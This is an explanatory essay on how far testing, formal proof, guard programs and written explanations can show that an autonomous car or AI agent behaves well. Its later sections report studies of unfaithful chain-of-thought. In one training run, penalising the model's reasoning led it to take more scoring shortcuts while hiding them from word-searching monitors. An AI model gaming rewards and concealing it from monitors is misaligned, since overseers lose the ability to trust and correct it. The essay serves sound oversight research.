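Whether a failure rate of one in a million is good enough depends on what the failures are. If 100,000 cars each met twenty doubtful shapes a day, that rate would produce two failures a day. That may be tolerable if the failures are needless stops, but not if they are collisions with people.

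The trials also have to be independent and resemble the driving the car will do. A million video frames from one sunny afternoon are closer to one trial than to a million, and they contain no evidence about snow. Engineers can simulate as much snow and as many near-collisions as they want, but then 3/*n* applies to failures in the simulator, and they need other evidence that simulated people behave like real ones.

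Somebody must also judge each trial. At one minute each, three million judgements take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years for one person working full time. A judge who wrongly reports a failure once in a thousand trials produces 3,000 false alarms. A judge who misses half of the real failures doubles the number of trials needed.

An automatic judge is cheaper but works only for failures that a machine can detect, such as a collision or a software crash. Software engineers have the same difficulty with "logic bugs", conflicts between what a program does and the unwritten rules for what it should do. For example, an online shop has a logic bug if it lets a customer use the same discount code forty times, even though nothing crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. An "oracle"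 is any means of checking whether a program's behaviour is correct. The researchers compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best.

So a language model can take over some of the judging, at least where the unwritten rule is easy to guess, such as what a discount code is for. But if our car drives on at 2% with a lorry behind it, whether it should have braked depends on how many hard stops are as bad as one collision with a person. A judge who would brake at 1% will count different trials as failures than a judge who would brake at 5%. Three million trials can therefore show that the car nearly always does what its judges would have wanted, but not that the judges were right.

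### Rice's theorem

Testing takes many trials, but no program can replace it by reading other programs and correctly reporting, for every one, whether it always acts ethically. This follows from a result that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 about properties of a program's behaviour, as opposed to properties of its text, such as its length. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

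The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose somebody had an infallible ethics checker. For any program *Q*, they could write a car program that first runs *Q* and then, if *Q* stops, drives in a way the checker approves. If *Q* never stops, the car never moves or responds to anything.

If a car that never responds counts as unethical, the new program is ethical exactly when *Q* stops. We could then use the ethics checker to determine whether *Q* stops, which Turing proved no procedure can do in every case. If never responding counts as ethical, we instead build the new program to drive at pedestrians once *Q* has stopped. The program is then unethical exactly when *Q* stops, so the checker would again do what Turing proved impossible.

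The argument that no procedure can decide for every program whether it always acts ethically has little to do with ethics. The same argument shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether it ever displays the number 7. It also assumes that "always acts ethically" picks out a definite set of behaviours, which no one has yet specified. Even a perfect ethical theory in perfect logical notation wouldn't help, because the difficulty comes from requiring one method that works on all programs.

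Engineers need to check only the program in the car, not every possible program, and they can write it so that it is easy to check. The program "if the probability exceeds 1%, brake" has no loops, always finishes and has only two possible outputs. A compiler, which translates code into instructions for a processor, is far more complicated, but *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists the C compiler CompCert among the early successes of formal verification. It contrasts these successes with the mathematician David Hilbert's dream of a mechanical method for settling every mathematical question. No such method exists, but people still prove theorems. Similarly, Rice's theorem allows a checker that returns "yes", "no" or "can't tell", and engineers can refuse to install any program that gets a "can't tell".

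Rice's theorem also assumes that programs have unlimited memory, which no real computer has. In principle, one could list and check every state of the car's computer, but a single megabyte of memory has 2 to the power of about eight million possible states, so nobody will do this for a large program. A neural network with a fixed number of layers is hard to verify because of its size and the missing definition of "pedestrian". The endless loop in Turing's argument isn't the obstacle, since such a network always finishes its calculation.

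One common approach is to leave the complicated program unproved and put a simple, proved one between it and the brakes. The network in our car could propose any action, but the simple program would brake whenever the radar reported a solid object within the stopping distance, and engineers could prove that it always would. They would still have to test the radar. By leaving the lorry out of the rule, they would also have decided that the car should brake regardless of what is behind it.

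Jahn and colleagues use this plan in GRACE, where a guard checks each step that the AI agent proposes. They require the kinds of action in its rules to be "decidable", meaning that a procedure can always determine whether a course of action, together with its effects, belongs to the kind. But the guard has to choose before the effects are known. Pressing the brake pedal belongs to the kind "stop before reaching the person" on a dry road but perhaps not on ice. Jahn and colleagues also concede that although explicit rules can be verified, fixed rules have to capture the full moral complexity of the situation in advance, which they hardly ever do. GRACE therefore lets an advisor add rules later, but each new rule changes the specification, so a proof about the old one may no longer apply.

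### What a written reason is worth

An end-to-end driving model has no braking rule for an engineer to verify. But a written explanation such as "there may be a person ahead, so I should brake" contains a description and a conclusion, and at least hints at a value premise. If the explanation accurately described how the model reached its decision, people could check the decision by reading it. In experiments by Manalu and colleagues, rewriting the decision in the text changed the car's path much less than blanking out the cameras did, which is one reason to doubt that such explanations are accurate.

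A simple test for language models is to give a model a reason to change its answer and see whether its explanation mentions that reason. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Inference-Time-Compute*, gave models multiple-choice questions and added hints such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". When a model switched its answer to D, the hint had made the difference, so an honest explanation would mention the professor. A version of Google's Gemini trained to reason at length in writing did so 54% of the time, compared with 14% for an ordinary version, but its explanations still left out what had changed the answer nearly half the time.

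Training can make a model's written reasoning less candid. Google released a model called Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the company's approach to its safety. The accompanying report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), includes an analysis of a small training run, separate from any model on sale, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. A shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task properly, as when a program recognises the test questions and prints stored answers.

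*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that words to do with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty on the text made the model mention them less. Anyone who monitored the model by searching for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse.

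Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 10% of its solutions and never reports one it didn't take. If it fails to mention 11.2% of them, a solution whose reasoning mentions no shortcut has a 1.2% chance of containing one. If it fails to mention 36.4%, the chance is 3.9%. Reasoning that mentions no shortcut is still evidence that the model did the work properly, but that evidence is about three times weaker in the second case. An admission is strong evidence in both cases, since models seldom have a reason to report shortcuts they didn't take. Google treats the run as an argument against penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

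These figures come from one small run, and other models may behave differently. Some can also control what they write in their reasoning better than people had realised. Cheng notes that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is better at this than any current one, but nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet. A model that can keep a subject out of its reasoning when told to could presumably do so for other reasons.

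Engineers can still use a written reason as a lead. Suppose our car drives on at 2% and writes "a lorry is close behind, so braking would be more dangerous". The engineers can check the rear camera's recording for a lorry, and debate whether a lorry at that distance justifies the risk to the person who may be ahead. They can then erase the lorry from the images, as Manalu and colleagues did with a truck, and run the model again. If the car still drives on, the lorry probably wasn't why it drove on the first time.
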